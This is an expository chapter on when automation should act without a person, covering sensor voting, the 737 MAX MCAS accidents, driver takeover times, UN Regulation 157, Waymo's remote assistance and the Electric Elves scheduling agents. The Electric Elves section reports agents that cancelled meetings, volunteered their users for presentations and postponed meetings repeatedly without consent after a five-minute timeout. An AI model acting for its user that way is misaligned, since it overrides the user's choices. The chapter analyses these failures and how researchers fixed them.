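Designers can reduce false triggers without accepting more missed ones by adding sensors. With three sensors, the system can act when at least two of them indicate danger. Let q be the probability that one sensor falsely indicates danger. There are three possible pairs of sensors, and if their errors are independent, a given pair has a probability of q² of being wrong together. The probability of a false trigger is therefore about 3q². (The exact figure is 3q² − 2q³, because adding up the pairs counts the case where all three are wrong three times.)

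The table compares this arrangement with others, for sensors that each give a false indication 1 time in 1,000 and miss a danger 1 time in 100.

| The system acts if danger is indicated by | False triggers per million safe intervals | Missed triggers per 10,000 dangers |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 1,000 | 100 |
| Either of two sensors | 2,000 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 | 199 |
| At least two of three sensors | 3 | 3 |

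With two sensors, the designer can make one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common. Voting among three sensors makes both much rarer. In the braking example, it would raise the proportion of correct triggers from 9% to about 97%.

The gain from voting depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's false indications have a cause that affects all three sensors at once, such as heavy spray or a fault in shared software. Voting cannot remove these errors, so they would add 50 false triggers per million intervals, raising the total from 3 to about 53. Only about 65% of the triggers in the braking example would then be right.

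In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze as the aircraft climbed after leaving Bilbao. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle becomes too large. The flight computers relied on the two frozen sensors, which agreed with each other, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not about to stall. It lost about 4,000 feet before the crew recovered by switching off some of the units that supplied the data.

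### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted without a request from the pilot, but only in manual flight with the flaps up.

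The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees different from the other sensor's. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 recorded 74.5 degrees while the right recorded 15.3. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and 157 people died.

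The design made a false trigger unusually dangerous. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains in its review of the aircraft that MCAS reset whenever a pilot corrected the stabiliser with the electric trim switch and then released the switch. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. Each time, it moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so the movements could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

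The official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), explains how MCAS could rely on a single sensor and still meet the certification requirements. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Under that rating, the rules did not require Boeing to use both sensors or to do the detailed fault analysis that might have exposed the weakness. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to each activation within 3 seconds and correct the stabiliser fully. Its simulator tests did not include repeated activations or a false sensor reading, which sets off several other alarms. In terms of the threshold for intervening, Boeing had given far too little weight to the harm of a false intervention.

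The crew that flew the same Lion Air aircraft the night before encountered the same fault. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, then used cutout switches to stop the automatic movement and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 never identified the problem. The flight manuals and training did not mention MCAS, and an alert meant to show disagreement between the sensors did not work on that aircraft.

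The rarity of false warnings may also have made the sensor look safer than it was. According to KNKT, Boeing counted 25 false stall warnings, mostly caused by angle-of-attack failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one every 10 million hours. But airliners rarely fly in the conditions that MCAS was meant for, so even such rare faults could cause a substantial share of its activations.

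In the redesigned system, MCAS does not act if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because comparing two sensors does not show which one is wrong. This reduces false triggers but increases missed ones. The choice is sensible here because Boeing and the FAA found in tests that the aircraft's behaviour in a stall met the requirements with or without MCAS. MCAS can also act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and a limit on the stabiliser's movement lets pilots keep control with the column alone.

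Comparing measurements could still miss an error that affects them in the same way. KNKT found that a wrongly set switch on the repair shop's test equipment could bias both measuring devices inside one angle-of-attack sensor. Comparing those devices with each other would not have revealed the error, but comparing the left and right sensors would, unless both were miscalibrated in the same way.

KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including maintenance errors and the crew's difficulty in handling the emergency, and does not rank them. The European regulator, EASA, describes MCAS as the main contributing cause of both accidents.

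### Who should have final authority

Many engineers hold that a person should always be able to overrule the automation. In aviation, this principle owes much to the NASA researcher Charles Billings, whose *Human-centered aircraft automation* (1991) proposed guidelines for making automation as useful as possible to pilots "without compromising human authority". The air traffic safety magazine HindSight applies the same reasoning to controllers, who must remain in command because they are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. To do so, they must take an active part, know what is going on and be able to monitor the automation, which must therefore be predictable.

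Inagaki and Sheridan object that the principle is right in some situations but not in others. A driver who has not seen the danger, or who has seen it with half a second left, has the authority to brake but cannot brake in time. If the computer has detected the danger but is allowed only to warn, the driver's authority does not prevent the crash.

Billings also argued in 1997 that users almost always know more than the machine about the situation and what it implies. Inagaki replies that this depends on who the user is. Airline pilots train throughout their careers, while most drivers stop training once they get a licence. A person's abilities also change with age and even from hour to hour, and machines improve.

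People under time pressure can respond badly even when their instruments show the right choice. In a flight-simulator experiment on engine failure during takeoff, participants received a "Go" or "Abort" message. Inagaki reports that some aircraft ran off the end of the runway when people had full authority, but none did when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff if it was too late for a person to stop safely.

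The 737 MAX accidents are the strongest evidence for Billings's view, because the machine was wrong and the pilots needed to overrule it. They also show that the authority to overrule a machine may not be enough. The Lion Air crew could have stopped MCAS with the cutout switches, but nobody had told them that MCAS existed. For them, the system failed the conditions in *HindSight* that operators should know what is going on and be able to predict what the automation will do. After that accident, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, the Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, but then found that adjusting the stabiliser by hand did not work.

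Drivers accept some automatic safety actions more readily than others. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) used a moving driving simulator to compare automatic safety actions with warnings and with no help. Both kinds of help prevented accidents. According to Inagaki and Sheridan's summary of the results, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. The computer made no mistakes in these experiments, so the drivers were not reacting to false triggers.

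Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it prohibit what they want to do. Another possible explanation is that drivers understand the reason for some interventions more easily than for others. When a car brakes for a stopped vehicle, the driver can look up and see why, but when it blocks a lane change, the reason is a car that the driver has not noticed. Consistent with this, *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) found that participants did not always appreciate an intervention when they did not understand its purpose. If understanding is the main problem, showing the driver the approaching car could make hard protection more acceptable.

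Soft protection is a compromise in which the machine can act first but the person can overrule it, as with the F-16's ground collision system. Hard protection is easier to justify when the person has no time to check whether the machine is right, false triggers are very rare, and the blocked action is unlikely to be the person's way out of another danger. The last condition may not hold for a lane change, which a driver might need to make to avoid another danger.

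### Responsibility after a machine takeover

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Read strictly, this would forbid a car to brake or steer without the driver's instruction. An amendment that took effect in 2016 allows systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they meet international technical rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

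The amendment makes such systems lawful, but drivers who use them generally remain responsible for driving safely. If a distracted driver follows another car too closely and the automatic brakes fail to prevent a collision, the driver is usually still at fault. The manufacturer may be liable if a defect made the brakes fail, or made them stop the car on a clear road.

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that responsibility should be connected to authority, and that it may be unwise to blame people for accidents they had no time to prevent because they were nominally in command. On this view, a manufacturer that uses hard protection should bear more responsibility for a false intervention, because the driver could not override it. With soft protection, a driver who forces the wheel against a correct intervention has made a choice and bears more responsibility for the result.

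Some laws already transfer responsibility along with control. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way a car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control, and a company is responsible instead. The immunity does not cover driver assistance such as emergency braking.

Much of the responsibility for the 737 MAX accidents fell on Boeing. In 2021 the company accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight and agreed not to blame the pilots.

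## Response time and the time budget for a handover

Boeing expected 737 MAX pilots to respond to a fault much faster than they did. Any design that depends on a person to take control has to allow for how long people really take. As with an operator's request, the times of the steps add up, and the total must fit into the time before harm occurs:

confirmation + alert + human takeover time + action ≤ time until the harm

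Confirmation is the time the system spends checking that the problem is real. The alert is the time the person needs to see or hear the signal, and the action is what they then do, such as braking. Subtracting the action from the right-hand side gives the time budget, because the budget ends at the last moment when starting to brake would still help. Driving researchers usually measure the time budget from the handover request until the car would reach the obstacle instead, which includes the action but leaves out the confirmation.

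### A fast driver and a slow one

A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 333 metres in 10 seconds. Suppose its sensors first detect a stationary lorry at that distance, and the car relies on its driver to brake. The car takes 1 second to confirm the detection and half a second to alert the driver. Hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, stops the car in 93 metres, which it would cover in 2.8 seconds at its original speed. That leaves the driver 10 − 1 − 0.5 − 2.8, or 5.7 seconds, to respond.

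| | Fast driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover time | 2.5 s | 7 s |
| Distance to the lorry when braking starts | 200 m | 50 m |
| Result | Stops 107 m short | Hits the lorry at about 81 km/h |

The slower driver crashes even though the average of the two takeover times is 4.75 seconds, nearly a second less than the time available. A designer who looked only at the average would wrongly think the design was safe.

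When a system has many drivers, its designer has to decide how many of the slowest ones the time budget should cover. Takeover times are skewed: most drivers take similar times, but a few take much longer. The next table assumes a log-normal distribution, a common model for such times, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a mean of 2.8.

| Takeover time the design allows for | Distance at which the car must detect the lorry | Drivers who respond too late |
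|---|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | 240 m | 40% |
| 5.7 s | 330 m | 5% |
| 8.0 s | 410 m | 1% |
| 11.7 s | 530 m | 0.1% |

Giving all but one driver in a thousand enough time to respond requires more than twice the detection distance that the mean response time suggests. Real response times may have an even longer tail, since a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all.

The car can also give the driver more time by slowing down while it waits. If it slows by 1 metre per second squared after the alert, the driver has 7.8 seconds instead of 5.7, and the share of drivers who respond too late falls from 5% to about 1%. If it slows by 2 metres per second squared, the limit of ordinary braking in the cruise control that Inagaki and colleagues described, it would stop about 5 metres short of the lorry even if the driver never responded.

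### The cost of more evidence

A system that waits for more evidence makes fewer false requests but leaves the driver less time to take over. Suppose the car takes a reading every half second, each reading has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely showing an obstacle, and the car issues a handover request only if every reading during the wait shows one. Suppose also that 5% of the false readings have a cause that persists, such as a metal bridge that the radar registers as a vehicle.

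| Confirmation time | Readings that must agree | False requests per million checks | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 s | 2 | 51 | 5% |
| 2 s | 4 | 50 | 10% |
| 3 s | 6 | 50 | 21% |

Waiting for a second reading removes most of the false requests and makes few additional drivers late. Only persistent errors remain after that, so waiting longer makes more drivers late without preventing any false requests. Each extra second also adds more late drivers than the one before, because the deadline moves into the range of times when most drivers respond.

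Confirmation by a second sensor takes no extra time if both sensors detect the lorry at the same time. But if the radar detects it at 333 metres and the camera only at 250, waiting for the camera uses up 2.5 seconds, and about 15% of drivers would respond too late. Some triggers, such as the EEG index, are too slow for this task. The index took 12 seconds to respond to a sudden drop, and the car reaches the lorry in 10.

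An earlier trigger gives the driver more time but rests on weaker evidence, because a distant object produces fewer and less certain readings. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a finding by Huang and Pitts that drivers can also mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. The car could instead give two alerts, telling the driver to look up as soon as it detects a possible problem and requesting the handover only once it has confirmed one. The driver could then get ready while the car is still checking, and a false alarm would only require a glance at the road.

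### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Its 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of what causes the differences. The distances in the last column are for a car at 120 km/h.

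| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time | Extra distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +44 m |
| Having a longer time budget | +1.35 s | +45 m |
| Having the eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +40 m |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s | +10 m |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | −33 m |
| Hearing the request instead of only seeing it | −1.41 s | −47 m |

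The figures for closed eyes and for audible requests come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

For several reasons, 2.72 seconds is probably too low for ordinary driving. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and practice made them about a second faster, whereas a driver on a motorway may not have had a handover request for months. Nearly all the studies used simulators. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, whom a designer most needs to know about. Zhang and colleagues warn that the risk of a collision depends on outliers rather than the mean, and that their analysis cannot show how much time would be safe. They also found that groups with a higher mean had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the average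 driver probably also produce more very slow responses.

Drivers on real roads have sometimes been faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average response time of 1.14 seconds. But the drivers were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

People also respond more slowly when they are given more time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues report the average takeover times from that review for the most common time budgets.

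| Time budget | Average human takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers who had 4 more seconds responded about 2 seconds later, which left them about 2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. A slow response is not always a bad sign, because drivers who have time may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel.

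Eriksson and Stanton then ran their own experiment, without emergencies or time pressure. Twenty-six people in a simulator at 70 mph received requests to take over at random moments, sometimes while reading, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. Drivers who were reading took longer and varied more. In another study that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average. Drivers in both studies could choose how long to take, so their times overstate what they would need in an emergency. The times are a better guide to planned handovers, such as one before a motorway exit, where a short deadline would rush drivers for no reason.

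### How much time to add

Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. From studies that recommended a budget, they calculated averages of 2.65 seconds for the takeover time and 6 seconds for the buffer. The buffer is large because it has to allow time for the manoeuvre and for drivers who are slower than average.

Experiments commonly use a time budget of 7 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 233 metres. Gold and colleagues (2013) tested budgets of 5 and 7 seconds at this speed and found average takeover times of 2.1 and 2.9 seconds, respectively, but drivers still had poor situation awareness with the longer budget. Körber and colleagues (2016) also tested 7 seconds at 120 km/h and concluded that drivers needed more time.

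Recommended time budgets in the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Those eight studies show that short budgets are harmful, but they cannot show where extra time stops helping. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results get worse again when the budget is much too long, mostly because drivers find the handover tedious or doubt that the request is real. They recommend experiments to measure this effect.

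They also propose that cars adjust the budget to the driver. A car that detects a phone in the driver's hand could request the handover more than a second earlier, provided the event is predictable, such as the end of a mapped road. When a lorry has just come into view, an earlier request is impossible, so the only options are to slow the car down or to keep drivers from holding a phone in the first place. Zhang and colleagues recommend the second option wherever an urgent handover is possible.

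### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Measured takeover time depends on which driver action marks its end. Some researchers measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure until the driver makes a deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure because the time to reach the controls hardly varies between situations, which suggests that reaching for them is largely a reflex.

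Neither definition measures situation awareness. A driver who hears a buzzer and sees red lights ahead can brake within 2 seconds without knowing whether a van is close behind or the next lane is free. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely. A design that aims only for a short takeover time could therefore encourage such responses. Researchers would learn more by also recording how close the car came to a collision and how sharply the driver braked or steered.

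Trust in the automation may also affect how quickly people resume control. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simulated air traffic control. Automation helped participants find aircraft on conflicting paths, but it sometimes missed a conflict, and they then had to notice and intervene. Participants periodically rated their trust, fatigue and workload.

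When a participant's trust rose above their own usual level, they responded more slowly to the next failure, but only if their average trust was at least as high as the group's. Workload had no effect, and people who were generally less tired than the others responded faster when their fatigue increased. The trust result fits the idea that people check a machine less often when they trust it, but the study did not manipulate trust, so something else may have changed both trust and response time.

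Nobody in this experiment received a handover request, so response times included the time to notice the failure, which is probably where trust has its largest effect. A loud request would remove much of that delay, but only for failures that the system detects. A designer who expects silent failures should allow more time for people who have seen the automation work well for months than for people who are new to it.

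### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum waiting time for cars with automated lane keeping systems. These systems perform the driving task in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h. An amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), has been in force since 4 January 2023. The amendment raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and on stopping safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a record of regulatory changes.

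Under the regulation, a handover proceeds as follows:

1. The system issues a handover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If it knows about an event in advance, it must ask early enough that the car could still stop before the event if the driver never answered. If the event is unexpected, it must ask as soon as it detects it.
2. Any screen that the driver was using for something else switches off, as UNECE explains in the regulation's introduction. The request must become more insistent after 4 seconds at most.
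3. The system keeps driving while it waits. Holding the wheel completes the handover only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road.
4. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

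After a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

The distance this takes depends on speed. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 35 while stopping, about 200 metres in all. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres and another 163 while stopping, about 525 in all. A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, but sensors may not detect an obstacle at that distance. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or steer by itself when a collision is imminent. The 10 seconds apply to handovers that can wait, and the driver in the lorry example would not have to save the car.

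Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, but some of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers would have needed longer. Their cars would then start to slow down, which is much less serious than a crash, although stopping in a motorway lane is also risky. The attention check helps too, but a driver who looked up a second ago may not yet understand what they see.

The regulation covers only lane keeping systems with a driver on board. The UN forum that adopted it has also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving, which would include vehicles without a driver.

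### One person supervising many machines

Driverless taxis have nobody on board to take over, so the companies that run them employ remote staff who help many cars. This adds a term to the time budget:

confirmation + alert + wait for a free operator + human takeover time + action ≤ time until the harm

The wait for a remote assistant depends on how many other cars request help at the same time. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. The assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can reject their advice. A person takes over only part of a decision, while the car continues to steer and brake itself.

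The fan-out formula roughly estimates how many cars one assistant can help. If a question takes 30 seconds to answer and a car normally drives for an hour between questions, one person could support 3,600 ÷ 30 + 1, or 121 cars, so 43 is well within the limit. If something makes every car ask after 2 minutes instead, one person can support only 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five cars.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a sudden rise in these requests, which created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

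*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives more figures, some of them from Waymo. The 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the cars stood idle while they waited for answers. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

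If all 70 assistants were available to San Francisco and each answered two questions a minute, they would answer 140 a minute in total. With 829 cars sending questions, each car would get an answer about once every 355 seconds. If it drove for 120 seconds between questions and each answer took 30 seconds, it would spend the other 205 seconds waiting for an assistant. Waymo would need about 166 assistants to avoid a queue. If the cars requested help at only one dark signal in five, they would send about 79 questions a minute, which the original 70 assistants could easily handle.

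The request rate and the answering time are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact values. Once demand exceeds capacity, waits jump from seconds to minutes. The cause, as with the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft, is a condition that affects all of them at once. A designer who tests one car at a time, or assumes that the cars' requests are independent, will miss it.

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they send fewer requests, and KQED reports that it also improved staffing for major incidents. Reducing requests is more reliable than adding staff, because extra staff help only if enough of them are ready when the power fails. However, the car then sometimes makes decisions that a person would previously have checked. An operator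 could also answer once for a whole area, for instance by confirming that every signal in a district is out.

Calls also queued on the phone line that Waymo provides for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent most of a 53-minute call on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds. The law does not limit how long a car waits for an answer to its own request.

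Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a company has enough staff, because predicting a queue requires knowing how often its cars ask for help. In 2026, seven companies described their remote assistance to Senator Edward J. Markey's office for its *Remote Back Seat Operators* investigation, but all of them refused to give this figure. Most did report their network delays, typically between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds each way. These delays matter most when a remote worker drives the car, as Tesla allows at up to 10 mph. In San Francisco, the delays were far shorter than the wait for a person.

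A storm can also affect many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A pause prevents new trips but does not immediately help the cars already waiting. On the night of the power cut, Waymo suspended service at 5:55 pm, and the city received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 pm.

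## Planning for a person who may not answer

During the San Francisco power cut, a Waymo car at a dark signal could cross without help or ask a person and wait. A design with only these two options is brittle when the person may be busy or absent. If nobody answers, everyone who depends on the decision has to wait, but a system that always acts alone loses the judgement of a person who might have answered in seconds.

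It is not enough for the system to ask, wait a fixed time such as five minutes and then act, because the limit stays the same regardless of how likely an answer is or how much harm a wrong decision would do.

### Electric Elves and its first rules

Electric Elves was a team of software assistants, or agents, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each agent worked for one person and was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It could postpone a meeting when its user was late, volunteer the user for a presentation or order lunch. It reached the user through a workstation, handheld computer or mobile phone. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall that the project was meant to study coordination among agents, and that they had not expected the question of when an agent should decide for itself to become a research problem.

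Friday's user usually knew best whether they would make it to a meeting, but constant questions would have been a nuisance. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version of Friday learned two decision trees, or branching sets of rules, from examples. It used one to choose actions and the other to choose when to leave the decision to the user. Once it had left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without any word.

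The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but some dramatic failures remained. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered Tambe for an unwanted presentation. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

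The time limit had the same effect whether the next step was a short postponement or a cancellation. The repeated postponements had a different cause. Each one did little harm, but the rule did not account for their combined harm.

### Sequences of transfers

Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with transfer-of-control strategies, sequences of actions planned in advance. Some actions give the decision to a person or an agent, with or without a time limit. Others change the joint task to allow more time, for example by postponing a meeting. The sequence ends as soon as a person or an agent makes the decision.

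The researchers write H for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for changing the joint task. "Ask and wait" is H, "act alone" is A, and the five-minute rule is H(5)A. In the strategy HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides alone if there is still no answer. In ADH, the agent first tries to decide, postpones the task if it cannot decide in time, and then asks the human.

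Each H is a handover of one decision, and a final A is the fallback. Unlike slowing a car to a stop, a fallback such as cancelling a meeting with the director may be no safer than waiting.

Earlier methods often assumed that the person would answer promptly. Scerri and colleagues cite as an example Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut, which chose between acting, doing nothing and asking the user. That assumption is reasonable for someone sitting at the screen, but not for someone walking between buildings.

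### The expected utility of a strategy

To compare strategies, the researchers calculate the expected utility of each, which is its average value after subtracting costs. For a strategy that asks the human and lets the agent decide at time T, the calculation uses these quantities:

- Q<sub>H</sub>(t) and Q<sub>A</sub>(t) are the expected values of a decision that the human or the agent makes at time t, allowing for possible mistakes.
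- P(t) is the probability density of the human's response time, so P(t) dt is the chance that the answer arrives in a short interval dt at time t.
- W(t) is the total cost of having no decision until time t.

The expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q<sub>H</sub>(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q<sub>A</sub>(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers answers that arrive before T. The second is the value of the agent's decision at T multiplied by the chance that no answer has arrived by then.

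Postponing the task at time s costs an amount C and moves the clock for waiting costs back by V. If the human then answers at a later time t, the utility is

Q<sub>H</sub>(t) − W(s) − [W(t − V) − W(s − V)] − C

The two W terms in brackets give the cost of waiting after the postponement.

Scerri and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best in every situation. The agent should plan to take the decision back if, at some point, the expected harm from further delay exceeds the advantage of a human decision. If that harm grows at a steady rate and the human is equally likely to answer at any moment, the comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, however long it has already waited.

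Postponement is worthwhile if it reduces the expected waiting costs by more than C. In the case the researchers plotted, it helped most when the person answered at a moderate speed, because a quick person does not need the extra time and a very slow one probably won't answer within it.

### How long to wait

Suppose a human decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Answers arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so the average response takes 5 minutes, and a delay of t minutes costs 0.05 × t². (All these figures are invented.)

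Waiting a little longer brings a chance of gaining 4 points, worth 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 points a minute. The cost of delay rises by 0.1 × t points a minute. Waiting pays until the two are equal:

0.2 × 4 = 0.1 × t, so t = 8 minutes.

The chance of an answer by then is 1 − e<sup>−0.2 × 8</sup>, or about 80%. The next table compares this limit with others.

| Longest wait before the agent decides | Chance that the human decides | Expected utility |
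|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.0 |
| 3 minutes | 45% | 7.5 |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 8.0 |
| 15 minutes | 95% | 7.8 |
| No limit | 100% | 7.5 |

A limit of 15 minutes is nearly as good as the best one, so in this example the designer does not need a very precise estimate. But the calculation assumes that the person will answer eventually. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance they are away and will never answer. The longer the person is silent, the more likely it is that they are away, and after 5 minutes that chance has doubled to about 40%. The best limit falls to just under 5 minutes, and waiting without a limit becomes the worst choice. Waiting an hour for an absent person would lose 180 points.

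The agent could also postpone the task. Suppose the person is certain to answer eventually but hasn't after 8 minutes. Postponing the task by 8 minutes would return the penalty for further delay to its starting point. Asking and waiting up to 8 more minutes would again be worth 8.0 on average, compared with 6 for deciding now, so postponing is worthwhile if the penalty for doing so is less than 2.

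If every postponement carries a penalty of 1, the same reasoning applies 8 minutes later, and the agent will keep postponing for as long as nobody answers. This resembles the failure of the Friday that postponed a meeting almost 50 times. The remedy is to penalize repeated postponements more heavily, which the researchers did in the new version of Electric Elves. They also ruled out a fourth postponement.

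### The problem as a Markov decision process

A real agent has to choose among many sequences, and the situation changes while it waits. Scerri and colleagues therefore expressed the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. Each action brings a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities.

| Part of the model | What it contains here |
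|---|---|
| States | Who has control, whether they have answered, and the time |
| Actions | Give control to a person or agent, wait, or change the joint task |
| Transitions | After asking or waiting, either an answer arrives or time passes without one; a postponement moves the clock back |
| Rewards | The value of the decision, minus the costs of waiting and of any changes to the task |

A computer solves the model by repeatedly calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The result is a policy, which lists the best action for every state.

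In the invented example with one-minute steps, the chance of an answer in the next minute is 18%, which makes waiting another minute worth about 0.73 points. The delay loses 0.65 points in the seventh minute and 0.75 in the eighth, so the agent should decide after 7 minutes. With shorter steps, the result approaches the exact solution of 8 minutes.

The model for Friday's meetings had 2,800 states for each meeting. The states included the user's location, because users took 5 minutes on average to answer at a workstation but an hour on a handheld computer. The rewards covered the value of the meeting with and without the user, the time colleagues spent waiting, and a penalty for interrupting the user, which was larger for a message to a mobile phone than for a box on the user's screen.

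The researchers' estimates show why Friday needed a way to stop waiting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the expected utility was 14.8 if Friday acted alone, 41.9 if it asked the user and then acted if no answer came, and −277 if it asked and waited without a limit. The last figure is low partly because the researchers assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Adding a postponement between asking and acting raised the expected utility slightly when the user was in the office, but lowered it when the user was away from the department.

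### What happened in daily use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings had a delay or cancellation, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. The group also used auctions to choose who would present at research meetings. The agents picked the presenter in five of seven cases, and people stepped in on the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

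After the researchers introduced the new model, none of the earlier serious failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

This evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the planned sequences contributed. The new model also included a heavy penalty for cancellations, which the five-minute rule lacked. A simple rule against cancelling a meeting without the user's consent might also have prevented the worst mistakes, but the researchers did not compare the new system with such a rule. The users also belonged to the group that had built the system.

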